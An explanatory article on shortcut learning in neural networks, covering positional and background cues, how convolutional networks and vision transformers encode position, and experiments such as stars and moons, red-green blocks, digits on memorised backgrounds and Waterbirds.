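# Shortcut learning in neural networks: positional and background cues, and the wide-basin explanation

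## What a shortcut is and how to detect one

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model does well on data like its training data by relying on a cue its designers did not intend, and does badly once that cue no longer accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used this one name for a range of failures that machine-learning researchers had discussed under labels such as dataset bias, and that psychologists studying animals call unintended cue learning. One example is a network that classifies cows well on grass but fails when the cow stands on a beach. Another is a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and this together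 with the hospital's pneumonia rate gave a reasonably good prediction. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that technicians at different hospitals place the token in slightly different spots, so its position was part of the signal.

### Classifiers, loss and solutions

A classifier takes an input, here an image, and returns a label such as "3" or "7". A neural network calculates the label from the image using many adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. The network's architecture determines how these numbers enter the calculation, and training sets their values. Training usually starts from random values and then repeats the same steps: the network labels some of the training images, a *loss function* measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss.

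The *training loss* L(θ; D) of a deep neural network (DNN) with parameters θ is its average loss over the images in the training data D. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) defines a *solution* as any θ for which L(θ; D) is zero or, in practice, below a small threshold. A network at a solution labels practically all its training images correctly. There can be many solutions, and two of them may label images outside the training set differently.

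### Threes on the left, sevens on the right

Suppose a designer wants a network to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Each training image has one digit on a blank canvas, with every 3 in the left half and every 7 in the right half.

Both the digit's shape and its position predict the label in these images. Any property that predicts the label in the training data is a *cue*. Shape is the *intended feature*, the cue the designer wants the network to use, and position is an unintended one. The dataset is *confounded* because the two cues always vary together, so either is enough for a perfect score. Scimeca and colleagues call such a dataset "diagonal" because, in a table with shapes as rows and positions as columns, the training images fill only the cells on the diagonal. Here, two of the four cells are empty (3 on the right and 7 on the left).

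A network could therefore classify the training data correctly with a shape rule, which labels a 3 as "3" wherever it appears, or with a position rule, which labels anything on the left as "3". Three tests compare these rules. The first keeps the positions used in training. In the second, each digit appears on the left or the right with equal probability, regardless of its shape. The third swaps the sides, with every 3 on the right and every 7 on the left.

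| Rule | Usual positions | Random positions | Swapped positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Position rule | 100% | 50% | 0% |

The position rule scores 50% because half the randomly placed digits land on their usual side, and the rule gets all the others wrong. Scimeca and colleagues prove more generally that, with L classes and every combination of cues equally frequent, a rule that follows one cue perfectly scores 1/L when another cue determines the labels. With ten digits in ten positions, for example, the position rule would score 10%.

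If a network scores 100% on digits at their usual positions but 50% at random positions, it must be misclassifying nearly every digit that has changed sides, rather than guessing. Random placement leaves half the digits on their familiar side, where the network is still right. If it guessed on the other half, it would get half of those right too and score 75%.

In the random and swapped tests, the link between position and label is gone or reversed. Tests like these, whose images differ systematically from the training images, are called *out-of-distribution* (o.o.d.) tests. A *shortcut* is a decision rule, such as the position rule on this task, that works on data like the training data but fails when an unintended cue stops predicting the label.

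### Why the ordinary test set does not help

Researchers usually check a classifier by splitting the available images at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Statisticians describe the two parts as independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. This check can detect a network that has memorised its training images, but not one that uses the position rule, because every held-out 3 is also on the left and every held-out 7 on the right. The two rules return the same label for every test image, so any score computed from those labels is the same for both, however many more images are collected in the same way.

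D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the same point formally. Training minimises an error estimated on in-domain data, which by definition does not determine performance on other data. D'Amour and colleagues also found that training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, can produce predictors with different shortcuts.

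They distinguish this situation from one where the unintended cue improves the held-out score. In their example, a network for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, in which case the predictor with the best held-out score has to use the ink. With the 3s and 7s, the shape rule already scores 100%, so position cannot improve the score.

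*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target beyond the core (intended) feature during training, but not during deployment. The ink fits this definition. Strictly speaking, position in the running example does not, because a digit's shape already determines its label and position adds no information. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, observe that the field still has no unified formal definition. Some researchers define a shortcut by its failure when the data change, others by its lack of a causal link to the label, and others by its fragility under small adversarial changes to the input. For perfectly confounded data, defining a shortcut by its failure is the most practical option because an experimenter can check it directly.

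### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues ran such a check on a toy problem. They generated 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half with a white star and half with a white moon. Stars appeared only in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons only in the top left or bottom right. The left–right and top–bottom coordinates together predict the shape perfectly, but neither predicts it alone.

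The network had three fully connected layers of 1,024 units each, meaning that every unit receives every output of the layer before. The experimenters trained it for five passes through the data in batches of 100 images, or 200 updates in total. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only 51.0% on 2,000 new images, half stars and half moons, with the shapes placed at random over the whole canvas.

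Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a rule based on location, and its 51.0% test accuracy supports this well. The margin of chance on 2,000 images is about one percentage point, so 51.0% is indistinguishable from 50%. About half the test shapes would have landed in quarters where the network had seen them before, so a network that guessed only when a shape appeared in an unfamiliar quarter should have scored near 75%. This estimate is rough because some shapes straddle two quarters. A convolutional network, whose design makes location harder to use, scored 100% on both the training and the test images.

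The paper fits this result into a taxonomy of decision rules, four sets nested one inside the other:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. "Star whenever there is a white pixel" belongs here, since moons have white pixels too.
2. Rules that solve the training images. In the vocabulary of loss, these are what a network computes at a solution. Some of them overfit: they give the right output on the training images and the wrong one on new images of the same sort.
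3. Rules that also solve an i.i.d. test. For stars and moons the paper names three: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars.
4. The intended solution, which continues to work on o.o.d. tests.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails an o.o.d. one. The o.o.d. test needed to expose it depends on the cue. Moving the shapes defeats a rule based on location, but a rule based on counting pixels still works until the shapes change size. The convolutional network's perfect score therefore shows that it did not depend on location, but not that it used shape, since it could have counted pixels.

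### Designing the test

Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be hard enough that most current models struggle. The third requirement helps researchers decide where to spend effort. Experimenters can easily miss the second. The paper's example is testing a network trained on photographs with white noise, for which there is no right answer.

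Randomising or swapping positions changes a whole test set at once, which D'Amour and colleagues call a shifted evaluation. Their contrastive evaluation instead modifies single inputs and looks for unwanted changes in the output. For the digits, that would mean sliding one 3 from left to right and checking whether the label changes. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, reverses the correlation between background and class at test time, much as the swapped test does for position. It accepts that using context is not bad in itself, since people do it too, but considers a cue harmful when it alone can trigger a class with no object of that class in the image. By this criterion, position would be harmful if the model labelled a meaningless smudge on the left as "3".

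Li and colleagues quantify the comparison of cues using pairs of images that agree in one cue and differ in the other. Each pair scores 1 if the network gives both images the same label and 0 if it doesn't, minus 1 if the two images should share a label. The position rule scores −1 on two 3s on opposite sides, because it gives them different labels when they should share one. It scores +1 on a 3 and a 7 that are both on the left, because it gives them the same label when they should have different ones. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the average scores for the two kinds of pair, which for the position rule is (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. The shape rule scores 0 on both kinds, so its bias is 0. The confounded training set contains neither kind of pair, so this measurement needs new images, as the other tests do.

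Psychologists have long worked this way. Geirhos and colleagues cite a colleague's recollection of laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by fine differences in colour but were actually smelling the paint. Their apparent ability to distinguish the colours disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

### Has the network made a mistake?

An obvious objection is that there are no grounds for calling the network's rule wrong. Its task was to label the training images, it labelled every one correctly, and nothing in them favoured shape over position.

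Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between the two rules is "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data". In *Shortcuts*, a plain-language version published in The Gradient, three of the same researchers add that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer either location or shape, since both are valid solutions. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 relied on a causal definition. Where the others gave a reason for objecting to a cue, it was that the cue fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), may do harm (80) or is not what a human would use (53), with some papers giving several reasons. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers intend. They add that papers which demand generalisation seldom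 specify to which data, though no rule can generalise to all data. For example, the shape rule would also fail a test that labelled digits by their side of the canvas.

This is true, and the error lies in the mismatch between the rule and the task. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), what counts as bias "is defined by humans" and depends on the setting to which they want the model to generalise. If the designer wants a 3 to be labelled as a 3 wherever it appears, the position rule gives wrong answers, which anyone can count. If the task were instead to sort forms by which side someone had marked, the same network would be right, and one that used shape would be taking the shortcut. Calling a rule a shortcut means that a designer who deploys the network for the stated task will get wrong labels, without implying that the network is at fault.

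The objection also suggests a remedy, which is to break the confounding in the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a parallel case from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent should collect a coin that, during training, always lies at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the end, and it typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. Spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level during training was a fairly small break in the confounding, but it was enough for the agent to collect coins placed anywhere.

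The Gradient's remark that there is no reason to expect one rule over the other is true of the images, but which rule training produces also depends on the network. The fully connected network learned to classify by location, while the convolutional network did not, even though both were trained on the same stars and moons with the same loss function and optimiser.

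## How a network can read an object's position

### One weight for every pixel

In a fully connected network every pixel has its own weight, and this makes position very easy to read. Take the 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, and place each one on the left or right half of a black canvas 28 pixels high and 56 wide. Give every pixel in the left half a weight of +1 and every pixel in the right half a weight of −1. Then multiply each pixel's brightness by its weight and add up the results:

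s = (total brightness on the left) − (total brightness on the right)

Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. *MNIST mean and std*, a post on the DeepLearning.AI forum, gives the average pixel in the MNIST training images a brightness of 0.1307. An average digit therefore has 784 pixels × 0.1307, or about 102 units of ink, and its score s is about +102 on the left and −102 on the right. Thin digits have scores closer to zero, but their signs are all correct. The rule "3 if s is positive, 7 if it is negative" labels the whole training set correctly without recognising any shape, and a single unit of the network can compute it.

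The shape rule is harder to learn from these images. A black pixel has a brightness of 0, so an image does not change the first-layer weights attached to its black pixels. The 3s appear only on the left half of the canvas and the 7s only on the right, with the other half black, so no first-layer weight receives adjustments from both digits.

### Convolution and translation invariance

Geirhos and colleagues say in a footnote that a convolutional network would be "prevented from taking this shortcut by design". A convolutional layer replaces the separate weights with a *filter*, a small grid of weights, perhaps 5 by 5. The layer places the filter over one part of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products, and repeats this across the image. The sums form a new image, called a *feature map*. A layer usually has many filters, and the map from each one is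 a *channel*. Because the filter's weights are the same everywhere, moving a digit 28 pixels to the right also moves its pattern in the feature map 28 pixels to the right.

*Global pooling* then reduces each feature map to its average or maximum, which does not depend on where in the map the values lie. A 3 on the left therefore receives the same label as the same 3 on the right. A network with this property, called *translation invariance*, cannot follow the position rule, so the footnote is correct about such a network.

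Many real convolutional networks can read an object's position. Some older designs, such as AlexNet and VGG, pass their feature maps to fully connected layers, which have a weight for each location, so the +1 and −1 detector works there too. Later designs such as ResNet use global average pooling instead, and researchers commonly assumed that these networks ignored position. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that they can use position, and traced this ability to how convolution treats the edge of an image.

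### What happens at the border

A filter five pixels wide, centred on the first pixel of a row, extends two pixels past the edge. Designers usually use *same* convolution, in which they surround the image with zeros (*zero padding*) and centre the filter on every real pixel, so the feature map is the same size as the image.

Kayhan and van Gemert counted how many times the layer uses each pixel. The pixel at position a lies under the filter when the filter's centre is at a − 2, a − 1, a, a + 1 or a + 2. For the first pixel these centres are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, but the filter is never centred at −1 or 0, so the layer uses this pixel three times. It uses the second pixel four times, because only the centre at 0 is missing. It uses each pixel from the third onwards five times, until the count falls again near the opposite edge. In general, a filter of width 2k + 1 uses an interior pixel 2k +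 1 times, but a pixel at position a ≤ k only a + k times.

These missing uses are enough to reveal position. Suppose the rightmost weight of the filter is 1 and the other four are 0. The output at each position is then the pixel two places to the right, so the feature map is a copy of the image moved two pixels to the left. Global max pooling returns 1 for a white pixel at the far right but 0 for a white pixel in the first or second column, because that pixel has moved off the map.

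Kayhan and van Gemert trained a network of this kind, with one layer, a single 5 by 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling, to tell whether a patch lay in the top left or bottom right corner of an image. The patch was identical in both classes, so a translation-invariant network would have scored 50%, but this network classified the location perfectly.

One such layer would not be enough for the 3s and 7s. According to Labelbox's *MNIST Handwritten Digit Dataset*, each digit fits a 20 by 20 box centred in its image, which typically leaves a few black pixels between the ink and the border. But fourteen stacked layers that each move the image two pixels to the left move it 28 pixels in all, the width of the left half. This moves every 3 off the map and every 7 into the left half, so global max pooling returns 0 for the 3s and a positive number for the 7s. This proves that a convolutional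 network can represent the position rule, but not that training would arrive at these weights. Most real networks need fewer layers because they shrink their feature maps along the way, and a step of two in a small map covers many pixels of the original image.

### How far from the border it works

Kayhan and van Gemert tested whether the effect weakens with distance from the edges. They shrank 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to 56 by 56 pixels. They placed each one in the top left and in the bottom right of a black square of 112 by 112 pixels, then added a black border of up to 512 pixels on every side. The networks had to classify each image by the corner of the square that held the photograph.

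BagNet-33, in which each output depends on a region of 33 by 33 pixels, succeeded close to the border and failed farther from it. ResNet-18 could still identify the corner with a border of 128 pixels. Every pixel in a standard 224 by 224 ImageNet image is within 112 pixels of an edge, and on the digit canvas the largest such distance is about 14. The border can therefore influence ResNet-18's processing of every part of an ordinary image.

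The experimenters also froze the convolutional weights and trained only the final classifier. Networks with random weights could locate the photograph when it was fairly near the border. Networks with weights from ordinary ImageNet training, which doesn't involve reporting position, could locate it further from the border. Networks trained from scratch on the corner task could locate it at the greatest distance.

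### Red to the left of green

The task required all these networks to report position. Kayhan and van Gemert also built a confounded dataset in which another rule was available. Each image showed a red and a green block, both 4 by 4 pixels, on a black canvas of 32 by 32. The red block was to the left of the green one in class 1 and to the right in class 2. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top in class 1 and near the bottom in class 2, so a network could use either the order of the colours or the blocks' vertical position. One test set kept these vertical positions, and the other was identical except that they were swapped between the classes.

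They trained four-layer convolutional networks with global max pooling on 2,000 images, ten times for each way of handling the border. *Valid* convolution uses no padding, so the filter stays entirely inside the image. *Circular* padding fills the space beyond each edge with pixels from the opposite edge. *Full* convolution adds enough zeros for every weight in the filter to pass over every pixel.

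| Border handling | Uses of pixels 1 to 5 (filter of width 5) | Accuracy, usual heights | Accuracy, swapped heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, no padding | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Same, circular padding | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, zero padding | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 89.7% | 89.7% |

A rule based only on position scores 0% when the positions are swapped. The networks without padding scored at most 0.2%, and those with ordinary zero padding did little better. This is direct evidence against the footnote as a general claim, because these convolutional networks with global pooling took a positional shortcut when a rule that ignored position was available. Such networks do not always do so, as the stars and moons showed.

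The two scores were identical when the layers used every pixel equally often, as they must be if moving the blocks changes nothing. These networks had to learn the order of the colours, and did so imperfectly. Kayhan and van Gemert attribute the weaker result with circular padding to the new content it introduces at the edges. In this task, circular padding joins the left and right edges, which puts red both to the left and to the right of green.

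### Full convolution as a remedy

Kayhan and van Gemert recommend full convolution, which also helps with photographs. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they shifted the test images diagonally by up to 64 pixels. Full convolution raised ResNet-18's average accuracy from 79.4% to 82.7%, and that of the much deeper ResNet-101 from 87.0% to 87.8%. With only 50 training images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it improved ResNet-50 from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with the full training set ResNet-50 performed about equally well with or without it. Full convolution made ResNet-50 take 15% longer to train. Kayhan and van Gemert accept that a network should use position where it really distinguishes the classes, and say the difficulty is stopping it from using accidental correlations in limited data.

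Full convolution may not hide position altogether. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks already trained to classify ImageNet and trained one small convolutional layer to turn their feature maps into a map of horizontal position. The target was the same for every image, a smooth ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right. The rank correlation between output and target, where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. Without a trained network underneath, the small layer reached only 0.01. For ResNet-152 the correlation rose to 0.99 on plain white images, where only the borders could distinguish left from right. Removing the zero padding from VGG-16 reduced its correlation from 0.74 to 0.38.

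That last comparison is not quite fair, because VGG-16 was trained with padding. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a separate five-layer network for each kind of border. Zero padding again gave the highest correlation of the common types (0.41), followed by circular padding (0.30), and no padding gave the lowest (0.20).

This experiment measured something different from the red and green experiment, which is why the results look reversed. In the red and green experiment, the networks without padding depended on position most, and circular padding removed the dependence. Here, the small read-out layer had to recover the location of every point in a photograph. A frame of zeros helps with that, and so, to a lesser degree, does the seam that circular padding creates where opposite edges of the photograph meet. *An analytic theory of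 creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) describes the same effect of zero padding in image generators, where the zeros around a pixel indicate whether it lies in a corner, along an edge or in the interior. The coloured blocks in the red and green experiment were on a black canvas, where padding of zeros looks like more canvas and wrapping leaves no seam. There it mattered more whether part of an object fell off the feature map, which happens most without padding.

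Full convolution prevents that loss, but it also puts a wider frame of zeros around the image. When Islam and colleagues used their small read-out layer without a trained network, adding one ring of zeros raised the correlation from 0.01 to 0.27. Two rings, which amount to full convolution for the layer's 3 by 3 filter, raised it to 0.40. Full convolution is therefore a good remedy for digits on a black canvas, but it is less certain to work for photographs, where the frame remains visible.

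### Position after global pooling

Global pooling discards the location of values within each channel but keeps the channels separate. It can therefore preserve location information from the convolutional layers that it was expected to remove. If one channel responds only to objects on the left and another only to objects on the right, comparing their averages shows which side an object is on.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested this by placing small photographs in one cell of a black grid and training a ResNet-18 to identify the cell from its pooled channels. It scored 100% on grids of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7, and padding with reflected or repeated border pixels worked as well as padding with zeros. When they shuffled the channels' order after pooling, accuracy fell to 78.8%, 37.8% and 21.4%. Object recognition accuracy fell much less,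 from 82.6% to 73.6% on the smallest grid. They conclude that the network encodes position mainly in the order of the channels. Some position information must survive shuffling, however, because the 21.4% accuracy on the 7 by 7 grid is well above the 2% expected from guessing.

The same paper proposes a remedy that leaves the border unchanged. It adds a training penalty on the difference between the pooled channels for two shifted crops of the same image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the network trained with this penalty gave the same label before and after a shift of up to eight pixels in 85.6% of cases, up from 70.1%, with no loss of accuracy.

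Shrinking the feature maps also weakens translation invariance. A layer that keeps one value from each pair of neighbouring pixels may produce a different map when the image moves by one pixel, because different pixels form the pairs. Moving the image by two pixels restores the original pairing. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found periodic patterns of this kind in VGG-based networks even after global average pooling had made the networks far less sensitive to shifts. Because the pattern repeats across the image, a network cannot distinguish left from right using the pattern alone.

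### Vision transformers

Vision transformers, which many image systems now use in place of convolutional networks, receive position from their designers. As Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025) explain in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, the network cuts the image into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and adds a *position embedding*, a second list that belongs to the patch's location:

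Y_i = Linear(X_i) + P_i

Here X_i holds the pixels of patch i and P_i is the embedding for its location. Later layers update each patch's list using the others through an operation called *attention*, which does not depend on the patches' order, so shuffling them would make no difference without the embeddings. Each patch's list combines its ink with its location, so a later layer can respond to ink on the left. The embeddings alone do not locate a digit, because every image has the same set.

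Bruintjes and van Gemert estimated what share of a trained transformer's output came from its position embeddings. They tested the measure on shrunken photographs, placing some classes always in the same corner and others in a random corner. The share was significantly higher for the classes with a fixed corner, although the two groups overlapped. On real data, the value of position varied with the task. Transformers did better without position embeddings on satellite images, where the camera's position is arbitrary, but much worse on house numbers, where the task is to read the middle digit.

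They therefore added a single learned number that scales the embeddings up or down. On the satellite images this raised accuracy from 90.7% to 91.8%. But it offers little protection against a positional shortcut, because the number is learned by reducing the training loss. If every 3 is on the left, position helps reduce that loss, and nothing in the data pushes the number down.

Newer transformers often encode the distance between patches instead of their absolute locations, but their outputs can still reveal where an object is. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What DINO saw* by fitting a linear formula that predicts each patch's coordinates from the network's output for that patch. They used microscope images with no preferred direction and reported R², which is 1 for perfect prediction. DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images with absolute embeddings, scored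 0.86. Its successor DINOv3, which uses a relative method called rotary encoding, scored 0.97. Four transformers trained with supervision, including one with rotary encoding, scored between 0.07 and 0.21, so the training task seems to matter more here than the encoding. The supervised networks may still use position despite their low scores, because a classifier can use location in its early layers without preserving it in the output for each patch. Bruintjes and van Gemert found supervised classifiers that clearly depended on location.

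Pawlowsky and colleagues then trained a single attention layer to produce a grid of coordinates from a fixed random input. It succeeded with absolute embeddings and with rotary encoding, but failed with no encoding and with ALiBi, which only adjusts the attention between two patches according to their distance. Retraining DINOv2 with a version of ALiBi that treats opposite edges as adjacent reduced its R² from 0.86 to −0.06, so the formula no longer predicted location. The retrained network performed about as well as the original on standard tests of dividing photographs into objects, but on enlarged images its output followed local colour and texture more than the whole object.

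## Position and background shortcuts in digit and image experiments

In the stars-and-moons and red-and-green-blocks examples, the unintended cue was the position of the objects. Other experimenters make the class predictable from the position of a mark added to each image, or from the background. Each shortcut requires different visual information, so a network that resists a positional mark may still depend heavily on backgrounds.

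### A white square in a different place for each class

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, put a 4-by-4-pixel white square into their training images, in a different place for each class. They used four standard collections of small images: the MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). The square covers 16 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, or about 2%, so it hides little of the digit. It looks the same in every class, so it predicts the label only through its location.

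They trained fully connected networks (also called multilayer perceptrons), convolutional networks and vision transformers on these images. They tested each network on images with the squares in their usual places and on images without squares. Their main measure is the difference between the two accuracies. With ten equally common classes, a network that used only the square would score 100% with it and about 10% without it, a difference of 90 points. A network that ignored the square would have a difference of zero.

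On all four collections, accuracy was nearly perfect with the squares and much lower without them. The difference was largest for the transformers, smallest for the convolutional networks, and in between for the fully connected networks. The paper plots the accuracies in charts and gives only this ranking in words.

The ranking is roughly what one would expect from the three architectures. Fully connected networks and transformers have direct access to location, whereas a convolutional network has to derive it from the borders of the image. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) also tested transformers without position embeddings, but they report the result inconsistently. According to the opening summary, these transformers made almost no use of the real image features, but the results section has them doing better than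 ordinary transformers and coming close to the convolutional networks. The results section is more plausible, because a transformer without position embeddings has no direct information about where the square is.

It is less clear that transformers are more prone to shortcuts in general. Transformers trained from scratch on small images often do poorly even without a shortcut, so some of the accuracy difference reflects this weakness rather than dependence on the square. Training the same architecture on images whose marks do not predict the label would separate the two effects, but neither version of the study describes this control.

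Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, did include it in a related experiment. They blended a small MNIST digit into the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 image. In one training set the digit was random. In the other it matched the class in more than 99% of images, with an 8, for example, on the images of class 8. They tested all the networks on images with random digits. These are the error rates for networks trained from scratch with a common optimiser, AdamW:

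| Network | Faint digit, random in training | Faint digit, matched in training | Strong digit, random in training | Strong digit, matched in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti (transformer) | 18.4% | 25.2% | 18.7% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 6.7% | 35.1% | 7.0% | 48.4% |
| VGG-11 (convolutional) | 6.7% | 46.1% | 7.0% | 57.5% |

The transformer made far more errors than the convolutional networks when the digits were random, which is the weakness the control is meant to reveal. When the faint digit predicted the class, the transformer's error rose by only 6.8 points, compared with 28.4 for ResNet-18 and 39.4 for VGG-11. With the strong digit, the three increases were similar (44.6, 41.4 and 50.5 points, respectively). The digit was always in the same corner in this experiment, so a network had to recognise its appearance, not its location, and position embeddings gave the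 transformer no special advantage. The ranking from the white squares is therefore best read as a result about cues defined by their location.

The white-square test also has a limit when the square and the object indicate different classes. Removing the square shows whether the network has learned anything useful about the object, but not which cue it follows when the two conflict. A network that had learned both cues might classify ordinary digits very well and still label a 3 as "7" when the square was in the place for 7s. Detecting this would require test images with squares in the wrong places, as in the swapped test for the 3s and 7s.

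### Learning rate and length of training

The *learning rate* sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each update. Suhail and Sethi found that the accuracy difference was larger at higher learning rates in all three architectures. They suggest that a network trained in large steps quickly learns whatever is easiest, while small steps give it time to learn features of the object. They also found that accuracy on ordinary images kept falling relative to accuracy with the squares as training continued.

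These may be the same effect. After the same number of passes through the data, a network with a lower learning rate has usually made less progress, so it may depend less on the square only because it is at an earlier stage of training. Comparing the networks at the same training loss would separate the two explanations, but the study doesn't report this comparison. Its learning-rate result is therefore weak evidence that small steps lead to a different kind of solution.

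The study also used each trained classifier to reconstruct images resembling its training data. Images reconstructed from convolutional networks kept some features of the objects, while those from transformers showed mostly the added squares. This agrees with the accuracy results, but the reconstructions come from a separate generator whose loss function has nine terms, and the study compared the images by eye.

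### Digits on memorised backgrounds

The background can also predict the label, and an experimenter can control how hard this shortcut is to learn. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) did this by placing black silhouettes of MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had its own set of N photographs, with no overlap between sets. With N = 4, every training image of a 3 had one of the same four photographs behind it.

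The photographs behind the 3s had nothing in common except their assigned digit. To use the background, a network had to memorise which digit went with each of the 10N photographs, from 10 photographs at N = 1 to 640 at N = 64, the largest value in the thesis. Raising N makes the shortcut harder to learn but leaves the digits unchanged.

Hidayat tested the networks in two ways. The *reshuffled* test used the training photographs but reassigned the sets to other digits, so the photographs that used to appear behind the 3s might now appear behind the 7s. The *new-background* test used photographs that had not appeared in training.

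A network may have memorised which photograph goes with which digit while also having learned a little about the digits' shapes. On a reshuffled image, the memorised photograph points strongly to the wrong digit, and the weak shape information may not be enough to outweigh it. A new photograph has no memorised label, so the same shape information may produce the right answer. But new photographs also introduce unfamiliar colours and textures, which could cause errors even in a network that never used the background to predict the digit. The reshuffled test therefore measures more cleanly whether a network follows the shortcut, while the new-background test is closer to using a classifier in a new place.

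The main network was LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters. Each result is an average over five generated datasets and four random starts. Hidayat also tested *ensembles*, which average the probabilities that up to eight networks with different random starts assign to each digit.

| Photographs per digit (N) | Test | One network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reshuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
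| 4 | New backgrounds | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| 8 | Reshuffled | 71.3% | 88.4% |

With very few photographs per digit, the networks almost always classified by the background in the reshuffled test. With 32 or more, a single network scored above 91%. A control network given only the digits scored about 94%, so the digits contained enough information to classify them accurately.

The ensemble's largest gain in the reshuffled test was 17.1 percentage points, at N = 8, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.4 to 26.8. With new backgrounds the largest gain was 21.9 points, at N = 4. Averaging can help only when the networks make different mistakes. At small N they all memorise the photographs and make the same mistakes, and at large N they make few mistakes. At intermediate N, some random starts produce networks that depend much more on the background than others, and averaging can correct their mistakes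 using the better networks' outputs. Most of the gain at N = 8 came from adding one more network.

Hidayat also counted how often the predicted label was the digit originally paired with the photograph. At N = 8 this happened for 26.9% of images with one network and 16.3% with the ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy was 88.4%, which adds up with the 16.3% to 104.7%. This is possible only if some digits kept their own photographs in the reshuffle. A network that ignored the background would therefore still score above zero on this count, so 16.3% overstates the ensemble's remaining dependence on the background.

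The 17.1-point gain also depends on an unusual choice of loss function. Hidayat trained the main networks with mean squared error, whereas most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. At N = 8, a single network scored 33.1 points lower with cross-entropy than with mean squared error, and the ensemble scored 51.1 points lower. Both ended up at about 38%, so the ensemble gained nothing. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at N = 16, and an ensemble used as a remedy with this standard loss is likely to bring a benefit closer to that than to 17.1 points.

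Larger networks did worse at N = 8. On the reshuffled test, LeNet scored 71.3%, while two wide ResNets with about 175,000 and 369,000 parameters scored 13.0% and 26.6%. Hidayat suggests that a larger network can memorise more photographs and so relies less on the digits. This is plausible, but parameter count cannot be the whole explanation, since the larger ResNet did better than the smaller one. Hidayat also excluded ResNet runs that failed to learn the training task properly, including half of the smaller ResNet's runs at N = 64. He presents the comparison as a result about this benchmark, not about network size in general.

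### Waterbirds

In photographs, a background cue is usually a kind of scene, such as water or forest, and a network can recognise it in new pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs, labelled each one a waterbird (such as a gull or a mallard) or a landbird, and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

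Unlike the 3s and 7s, this dataset is not perfectly confounded, so a network that used only the background would get 5% of the training images wrong. To reach a training loss near zero, it must also either recognise the birds or memorise those images.

The usual score for Waterbirds is *worst-group accuracy*. Experimenters divide the test images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report the lowest of the four accuracies. When they average the accuracies, they weight each group by its share of the training set. A model that classified images only by background would therefore have an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

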